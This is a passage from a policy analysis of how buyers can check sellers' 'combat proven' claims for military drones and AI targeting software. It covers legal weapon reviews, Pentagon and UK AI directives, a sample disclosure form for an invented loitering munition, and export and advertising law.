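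*An empirical investigation into the drivers of the international demand* (Saitova, Zomer and Beeres, 2026) tested six influences on countries' demand for combat aircraft since the Cold War. It used one statistical model for whether a country placed an order and others for how much airpower it ordered and owned. A domestic combat aircraft industry had the strongest and most consistent effect. Income per person and military spending were statistically significant but explained little.

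All six influences describe the buying country, and the aircraft's combat record is not among them. The study therefore helps explain which countries buy combat aircraft, but not why a buyer picks one model over another. Saitova and colleagues chose influences that earlier research had already found significant, so a factor that few people had tested was unlikely to be included.

*A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (2018) analyses the arms trade as a network in which countries start and maintain trade links. It finds that Israel stands out among exporters for doing both, and attributes this to internationally competitive weapons and to advantages and learning that build up over time. Combat use might have contributed to either, but Israel would show the same pattern if it had simply built good products and kept its customers.

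Share prices are a poor substitute for sales data. *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026), an event study, compares share returns after an event with the returns investors would normally have expected. Shares in the largest arms companies returned an average of 10 percentage points more than expected after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the response to the Hamas attack of October 2023 was sharply different. Investors may have expected larger defence budgets after the invasion, which would also help companies whose weapons had never been used in combat.

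A sound study would compare sales of similar products before and after one of them was first used in combat. Suppose a drone gained four new buyer countries in the three years before its first use in a war and ten in the three years after. If similar drones that weren't used in the war went from four to seven over the same period, rising demand probably explains three of the six extra buyers. Combat use could explain the other three, but so could a price cut or a new export loan. Researchers would need many such comparisons to get a reliable average, and few weapons are used in war for the first time in any given year.

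The products being compared also need similar prices and similar support from their governments, and such matches are hard to find. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) notes that the TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. According to War on the Rocks, buyers of older American fighters wanted either a deep US commitment to the aircraft, as with the F-16, or a clear demonstration that it worked, as with the F-15. Bribery influenced some fighter sales, including sales of the Gripen, and a researcher who missed the bribes might attribute those sales to the aircraft's performance.

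Exports can also lead to combat use, because a weapon that many countries own has more chances to enter a war. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021) cites research that arms transfers make conflict more likely, longer and deadlier. A simple correlation between combat use and exports would therefore overstate how much combat helps sales.

The effect can disappear entirely, because a weapon's record is of little use to a customer who cannot get deliveries or spare parts. Russia used an enormous range of weapons in Ukraine, but its arms exports plummeted in 2020–2024, partly because its own army needed the output, as FMSH's *France becomes the world’s second-largest arms exporter* reports. The Washington Institute, an American research centre on the Middle East, adds that relying on a single supplier became a liability after the invasion and led countries to look elsewhere.

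### Venture capital and "prototype warfare"

A young company gains more than sales by being early. Schwarz (2025) argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that venture capital is changing both what armies buy and what they consider normal. Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies that may grow very quickly. About 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns, so the few successes may have to return 50 or even 100 times the investment.

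Schwarz puts the interval between funding rounds at 12 to 18 months, and the company should be worth more at each round. A Pentagon contract could take 18 to 24 months, so a careful company might run out of money while waiting for its first large order. In the example above, suppose that a year's delay also costs the company €40 million in funding. G then rises to €60 million, and selling early pays even when the buyer is a unit that sees every failure.

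Combat testing can help start-ups raise money before an army buys anything. *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) describes Darkstar, an initiative that connects weapons companies with Ukrainian brigades so that start-ups can "battle test" their products. Schwarz, a political theorist, says this drives up the companies' valuations, but gives no figure. Investors who sell their shares before a product's failures come to light avoid the later losses.

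Schwarz also traces a change in military rules and language. The Pentagon has used "other transaction" agreements more, which let it buy outside the normal acquisition regulations, faster but with less oversight. Its 2022 guidebook on prototyping recommends failing fast and cheaply to learn. Schwarz connects this with what Marijn Hoijtink, a scholar of international security, calls "prototype warfare". Hoijtink describes a Silicon Valley style of military experimentation about "acting fast, taking risks and accepting, or adapting to failure".

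A company that tests a prototype on a range can choose who is exposed to it, but a test in war exposes soldiers and people near the target, and the civilians among them have not agreed to it. Schwarz argues that some of the harm from disrupting the defence market falls on people in the new weapons' line of fire, and that investors bear far less risk than those fighting in Ukraine.

This is convincing about incentives, but Schwarz does not show that venture-funded weapons fail more often than others. Raytheon, which did not depend on venture capital, kept advertising the Patriot's record in Desert Storm after the audits. Slow, expensive programmes with established companies do not guarantee reliability either. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the work did not produce an effective prototype, and the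 Army later transferred the contract to Anduril.

### The argument for learning at the front

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that Western armies give too much weight to reliability measured in peacetime. Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western programmes, with their reviews and certification, typically take five to ten years. Russia sends products to the front and revises them within weeks. China, in Ruzic's view, combines advanced commercial technology with quick state decisions, but outsiders can't confirm this directly because the process is too opaque. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a separate wartime system that other countries can learn from but not reproduce without a comparable threat.

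The main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs about $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent for it by mid-2024. Ruzic credits continuous revision for much of the Lancet's success, but concedes that technical reliability suffers under the Russian approach and that secrecy limits outside checks on failure rates. The claimed hit rate is also too high if it comes mainly from strikes that someone chose to film and publish. The Lancet clearly destroyed valuable equipment, but it is much less clear how reliable it became.

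Ruzic wants the Pentagon to make "cost-per-effect" its main measure when buying. This is the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results, such as targets destroyed. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one costs $30,000. But if only one munition in ten hits, the munitions also cost $300,000 per target. The measure therefore rewards reliability, provided that the calculation includes the munitions that miss.

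Cost per target does not reward safety, because a munition that hits a civilian car adds as much to it as one that lands in an empty field. Ruzic also proposes paying companies for confirmed effects in battle, which would give them a financial interest in how readily the army confirms hits. The proposals do include ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours, and American representatives who would collect data at the front. Those representatives would be very important, because neither the measure nor the contracts can work without honest records.

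Governments may pay for speed because of what their rivals are doing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that proving AI weapons in combat closes the gap between a prototype and a demonstrated effect, which leaves every rival less time to plan. A ministry that has just seen an opponent's drone work may fear falling behind and accept a less finished product. That fear could be justified, but a seller can profit from it even if the evidence of the opponent's success is mostly selected footage.

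Ruzic's case for learning at the front is right under some conditions, and a small calculation shows what they are. Suppose a drone fails on half its flights, and each monthly update removes a fifth of the remaining failures. After a year the failure rate is

0.5 × 0.8^12 ≈ 0.034

or about 3 percent, which may be better than a laboratory could achieve in the same time. If the engineers hear about only half the failures and each update removes a tenth of them instead, the rate after a year is about 14 percent. And if each update removes a fifth, but new software faults or Russian jammers add five percentage points every month, the rate is still about 27 percent after a year and never falls below 25.

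Fielding early improves reliability when crews notice failures and report them with usable data, engineers can fix faults faster than new ones appear, and someone checks that each repair works. Ukrainian drone makers who revise their products with front-line crews can often meet these conditions. A foreign ministry that buys the same drone and leaves it in a warehouse gets none of the benefit, because engineers can't learn from a drone that isn't used.

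The early failures also have to be tolerable. An army can lose a cheap reconnaissance drone and learn from it, but a mistaken strike kills people before engineers can update the software. If nobody investigates the strike, the engineers don't learn that there was a fault.

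## Rules that could make combat claims checkable

A ministry far from the fighting can check a combat claim only with records that the seller or a foreign army controls. Several existing rules could require someone to keep such records or show them to a buyer, although governments wrote most of them for other purposes.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the buyer as well as the country of origin, so a ministry cannot simply rely on the seller's legal opinion. Germany, Ukraine and the UK are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. The Pentagon still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

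A lawyer who has to judge whether soldiers can aim a weapon only at military targets needs evidence of what it hits. For a loitering munition that recognises vehicles, that evidence includes how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, and in what surroundings. A seller's count of combat missions does not show this, so a ministry that reviewed the weapon seriously would have to ask for better data.

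It is less clear whether a software update requires a new review, because the protocol does not mention updates. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross advises a new review when a modification alters the weapon's function. An update that lets a drone attack people as well as vehicles would need a review under that test, but a new menu layout would not. Retraining the recognition software is harder to classify, because the weapon's function stays the same but the software makes different errors.

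Suppose the software mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and each monthly update raises that share by a tenth. No single update looks important, but after a year the share is

0.02 × 1.1^12 ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percent. To catch this, the ministry would have to compare each version with the one its lawyers reviewed, not with last month's.

Article 36 has had little visible effect on sales claims. States do not have to publish their reviews, only a minority of the parties publicly describe a regular procedure, and no international body checks the results. A state can also leave software that proposes targets out of these reviews by treating it as an intelligence tool, although the article covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons.

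### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), deals with updates more explicitly. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If an operator selects the target and software only steers the drone to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, as are most of the drones with terminal guidance now on sale.

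Both types must go through realistic testing against an adversary who takes countermeasures, however the military buys them. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, a year of small updates can add up to a substantial change. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can also require further trials of each change, though it now has about half its former staff.

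The directive's definition of failure would be useful to any buyer because it includes failures caused by jamming, decoys and human error as well as by faulty parts. Under it, the HX-2's misses in the Donbas count as failures whether the cause was a weak transmitter or a Russian jammer, so a buyer can calculate a failure rate without first settling that dispute.

But the directive binds the Pentagon, not its suppliers. An American company that lends drones to a Ukrainian brigade can acquire a combat record from flights that no American tester planned or scored. For sales abroad, the directive refers to existing procedures on technology security and disclosure. It does not require anyone to show a foreign customer the test results.

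Targeting software can fall outside the directive more easily than drones can. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, even though the software that commands it may choose the target. The paper proposes covering any software that can select and engage targets without a person. This definition would still leave out a program like Lavender if an officer approved each name, however briefly.

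The Pentagon also may not follow its own rules well. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

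On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tightening the definitions and keeping the rest. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire, which killed three airmen near Patriot batteries in 2003. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded too quickly.

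### JSP 936 and the AI Model Arena

The British equivalent, JSP 936, covers more than weapons. The Ministry of Defence published this internal directive on "dependable" AI in November 2024. It requires teams that develop, buy or use AI to assess its legal, ethical and safety risks and its reliability throughout its life, and it makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for seeing that they do. Decision-support software therefore comes under the same policy as drones, which avoids the gap that CSIS found in the American directive. However, JSP 936 binds suppliers only through their contracts, and because it is policy and not law, the ministry can change it or grant exceptions without asking parliament.

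The ministry could get its own evidence from its AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing different suppliers' AI models on the same tests. Sellers can't choose the test, as in the American NIST trials of facial recognition. The Arena also has the same limits as those trials, and its scores would not have revealed the HX-2's catapult problems. If the ministry publishes rankings, suppliers will probably advertise them, so it should also publish the model version and test conditions.

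### A disclosure form for combat claims

The ministry has the most influence over a seller before it pays. It could require every bidder who cites combat use to complete a one-page form. The questions below are based on the proven-in-use conditions for industrial equipment, with civilian harm added. The answers are for an invented loitering munition, the Merle 3.

| Question | Seller's answer |
|---|---|
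| What is the claim? | "Combat proven in more than 2,400 missions" |
| Which version is on offer? | Merle 3 with software 3.2 |
| How often have forces used that version? | 180 attempted launches, March to May 2026 |
| What counts as a success? | The warhead explodes on the target the pilot confirmed |
| What were the results? | 96 successes, 51 failures, 33 unknown |
| Why did it fail? | 14 failed launches, 22 lost radio links, 15 misses after lock-on |
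| In what conditions? | Two sectors of one front, in spring; 60 attempts under heavy jamming, with 18 successes |
| What is different about the export model? | New video transmitter, never used in combat |
| What did it hit? | Investigators checked 30 of the 96 successes, chosen at random: 28 military vehicles, 2 civilian cars |
| Who scored the results? | Army analysts; investigators from outside the army checked the 30 strikes |
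| What has the seller left out? | Locations and jamming frequencies, available under a secrecy agreement |

Only 180 of the advertised 2,400 missions used the version on sale. Its success rate is 53 percent if the missions with unknown results failed and 72 percent if they succeeded. Under heavy jamming, it succeeded in 18 of 60 missions, or 30 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 19 to 43 percent. A ministry that expects heavy jamming should plan with the 30 percent rate and test the new transmitter first, since lost links were the most common cause of failure.

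The two civilian cars count as successes because the drone hit what the pilot had confirmed. Two of the 30 sampled successes is about 7 percent, which would mean about six civilian cars among all 96. The sample is small, and the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 22 percent. The investigators did not examine the other 84 attempts, so nobody knows whether a drone that missed its target hit a house.

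A seller could still evade the form. It might give a new version an old number, move embarrassing failures into the "unknown" row, or say that the army that used the drone will not release its logs. The ministry can deal with some of this by counting every unknown result as a failure, which gives the seller a reason to help crews keep better logs. It can also refuse to credit a combat claim when the answers are blank. If the contract treats the answers as warranties, the ministry can cancel it or recover money when they are false. None of this helps if the foreign army falsified the results, so the ministry still needs trials.

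The Pentagon already has something similar for AI, called "data cards" and "model cards", which document what a model learned from and how it performs. But *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found no binding standard for how to structure the data cards or label the data. One military service may therefore have to reformat another's data before using it to test a model. A form for combat claims would have the same weakness if each ministry defined success in its own way.

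### Independent trials and payment

A Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the data the contractor used for training. A program can do well on pictures it has already learned from, so a test with those pictures is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. This rule would matter for companies that train on Ukraine's strike videos.

However, as Courtney reports, each American service decides for itself how large a sample it needs, which statistical methods are valid and which enemy countermeasures to simulate. The Navy does not automatically accept the Air Force's approval of a model, even for a similar task. Repeating the trial is sensible if conditions differ, but the services could share much of the work if they agreed on what counts as evidence. NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, with publication "where appropriate", according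 to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*.

Buyers also fail to carry lessons from one purchase to the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which reviewed 13 purchases, urged agencies, including the Pentagon, to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that agencies without a system for doing this cannot easily reuse good contract terms or improve their tests. An office may therefore not ask a seller the hard questions that another office has already asked.

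Tying payment to qualification, as Germany did with the HX-2 and Virtus, changes what a company gains by selling early. In the earlier example, an unfinished product brought in €20 million in extra sales, and the company stood to lose €50 million if other buyers learned of its failures. Now suppose the contract holds back €15 million until the product qualifies, and the unfinished product has a one in five chance of doing so. The expected gain is

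5 + 0.2 × 15 = €8 million

Selling early now pays only if the chance that other buyers hear of the failures is below 16 percent, compared with 40 percent before. The trial also raises that chance.

This arrangement can fail if the requirements are easy or if the ministry, under political pressure, declares a product qualified even though it hasn't met them. It is also hard on small companies, which may run out of money before the final payment. Germany's early orders for test munitions brought the companies some money while they were still proving the product. That seems better than paying for thousands of drones in advance or paying nothing until the end.

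### Advertising law

American consumer protection law already prohibits some unsupported claims about security products. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, announced a case against Evolv Technologies. The company sells AI scanners that check for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. In one incident, a student got a seven-inch knife into a school and someone was stabbed with it. Evolv settled without a fine, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

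A week later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. According to the FTC, the company lacked evidence for that claim. It had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not make claims about the software's accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable tests to support them.

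The same rule would suit "combat proven", but advertising law is rarely applied to arms sales. The FTC can act against deception of business customers as well as consumers, so the obstacle is mostly practical. The buyer is often a foreign ministry, the evidence is secret, and a government that has bought a bad weapon may not want to admit it publicly. Regulators also tend to assume that defence ministries can protect themselves. Much of the language is also too vague to disprove easily, since a drone that has flown one successful mission is arguably "battle-tested".

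Other laws cover part of the gap. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from a contractor that knowingly made false claims to get paid, but it does not protect a foreign customer. Securities law limits what a company that sells shares to the public can tell investors. Swarmer's figure of 100,000 combat missions appeared in an announcement of a share sale, so investors may have a legal remedy if such a figure is false. An army that buys the software may have to rely on its contract. Neither law helps much when a figure is true but leaves out the failures, unless the omission makes it misleading.

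### Arms fairs

Many buyers first hear combat claims at arms fairs, where organisers can decide what exhibitors show. At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, the organisers put black partitions around the stands of several Israeli companies, including Elbit and Rafael, after the companies refused to follow the French government's instruction to remove offensive weapons from display.

The restriction did not depend on whether the weapons worked, so an exhibitor with a purely defensive product could have made any claim it liked about its combat record. The partitions also attracted worldwide attention, and the companies remained free to meet customers elsewhere. Courts can overturn such limits, as in October 2024, when a Paris court ordered the organiser of Euronaval, a naval arms fair, to lift its restrictions on Israeli exhibitors.

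A trade fair organiser could instead require any exhibitor that displays the words "combat proven" to have a completed disclosure form available at its stand. This rule would apply equally to companies from every country, so it would be easier to defend in court. But fairs compete for exhibitors, and if only one fair required the form, it might lose exhibitors to its rivals.

### Export controls

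Export officials review many of the same products as buyers, but they use different criteria. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires states that have joined it to assess whether the weapons could be used to commit serious violations of the law of war or human rights, and to refuse the export if the risk is overriding. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. An official could reasonably count a high rate of wrongful strikes as part of the risk. But the treaty is mainly about what the customer is likely to do, and a genuine malfunction is usually not a serious violation.

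The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), comes closer to measuring performance because its lists contain technical thresholds. For example, the dual-use list includes drones that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. The controls are meant to keep capable technology away from the wrong customers, so a better product faces stricter controls and an unreliable one may face none. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each member decides which exports to license.

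The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which is binding, lets governments require a licence even for unlisted surveillance products if a customer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. That could stop a sale of spyware to an abusive police force. But neither the regulation nor the voluntary Pall Mall code requires the exporter to prove how many terrorists the spyware has helped catch.

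These systems have delayed or prevented particular exports, but they have done little about sales claims. Companies can sometimes avoid a country's controls by manufacturing elsewhere or working through a foreign partner. Governments could still use the licensing process, because exporters must hand over documents as part of it. Ukraine, for instance, already holds a test report for every codified product. It could require the exporter to give the customer that report, with secret details removed, as a condition of the permit.

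### When a military product moves to the police

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states wanted to keep those matters under national control. The Act therefore does not require a company that sells targeting software to a European army to test the software or disclose its accuracy.

The exemption depends on how a product is used, so the Act applies if a European police force buys facial recognition software that an army has used in war. The Act bans police from using such software to identify people in public spaces in real time, except for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. For permitted uses, the system normally counts as high-risk. Even if the software has worked well at a military checkpoint, its provider must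 still manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and state the software's accuracy in the instructions. Two trained people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. The Act does not cover Essex Police, because the UK has left the EU. Governments inside the EU might evade it by describing a police operation as a matter of national security. This is a particular danger with surveillance tools, because the same equipment can serve both criminal investigations and intelligence services.

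### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International rules could in principle apply to buyers and sellers in many countries at once. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to open a path towards a pact on lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). But the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler calls the result a minimal consensus (*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

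Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour during the conference. But the United States and Russia, which have much of the technology, are reluctant, and either can block a text because the convention works by consensus.

The decision has changed nothing for buyers yet, and the eventual text might not help them much. Governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If they choose one that covers only weapons acting without a person, sellers can avoid it by having an operator confirm the target. A rule about human control also would not require anyone to count failures. In 2019 the parties agreed on principles that call for legal reviews and for risk assessment during design and testing. If the experts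 turn those principles into specific duties, such as keeping logs and testing each substantially changed version, buyers could ask for the evidence those duties produce.

### Secrecy

Armies have good reasons to hide some of a weapon's record. If Russia learned that a drone loses its link at a particular frequency, it would concentrate its jammers on that frequency. An enemy often sees drones fall but may not know which fell because of jamming and which because of a bad battery.

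This is a reason to limit who sees the record, but it doesn't justify relying on the seller's summary. The invented form above leaves out locations and frequencies but still gives the number of failures. If the army that used the weapon does not trust the buyer with the rest, even under a secrecy agreement, an agency that both trust could score a random sample of the logs and report only the totals. The U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* already uses a similar division for waivers of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must notify Congress in unclassified form but may put sensitive details in a classified annex.

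Some information will remain unavailable, because an army at war may refuse to let anyone sample its logs and a small foreign customer has little power to insist. That customer should then treat the combat record as unknown and spend more on trials.

### Urgent need

In late September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", citing Ukraine's ability to adapt (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November he issued guidance to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Shorter approvals make sense here because soldiers under drone attack should not have to wait for a quarterly committee meeting.

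Directive 3000.09 already lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirement, though the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board might be able to set that aside. Congress must be told of a waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration. The law sets no maximum duration, so an emergency measure could become permanent. A fixed expiry date, with trials before any renewal, would let the military act quickly and still find out whether the weapon works.

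Record-keeping also doesn't have to slow anyone down. If crews spend two minutes logging each flight, all 180 uses of the Merle 3 take six hours, and automatic logging would save most of that time. Investigating strikes takes far longer and may have to wait until the fighting moves on, but crews have to save the video and coordinates at the time to make a later investigation possible.

Companies have an interest in how governments settle this trade-off. Toh and Ayoub observe that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, is to co-direct a Pentagon project on the future of warfare, which Hegseth announced in the same speech as the new command. Such a project needs sellers' knowledge, but sellers shouldn't decide how much proof their own products require.

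### Rivals without such rules

CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. CSIS says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, so the size of Russia's lead is uncertain. The concern about Russia's learning is still valid, and a ban on experiments would make the problem worse.

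Rules can require evidence without banning experiments. If Russia buys drones without checking them, unchecked Western drones do not become more accurate. An army that records its failures should also learn faster than one that films only its successes. CSIS itself wants systematic analysis after missions, so that forces know where autonomous systems fail. The objection is stronger against slow approvals and limits on what weapons may do, because a rival could gain an advantage by ignoring those.

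Honest sellers face a more immediate problem in the export market. A company that reports a 53 percent success rate may lose to a competitor that advertises "thousands of successful missions" and discloses nothing. If only one exporting country required the disclosure form, its companies would have good reason to complain. A buyer can avoid this disadvantage by requiring the form from every bidder, foreign or domestic, and giving no credit for combat claims made without it. The company that reported 53 percent then has the only combat record the buyer will credit, and a competitor that thinks its drone is better has a reason to disclose its figures.
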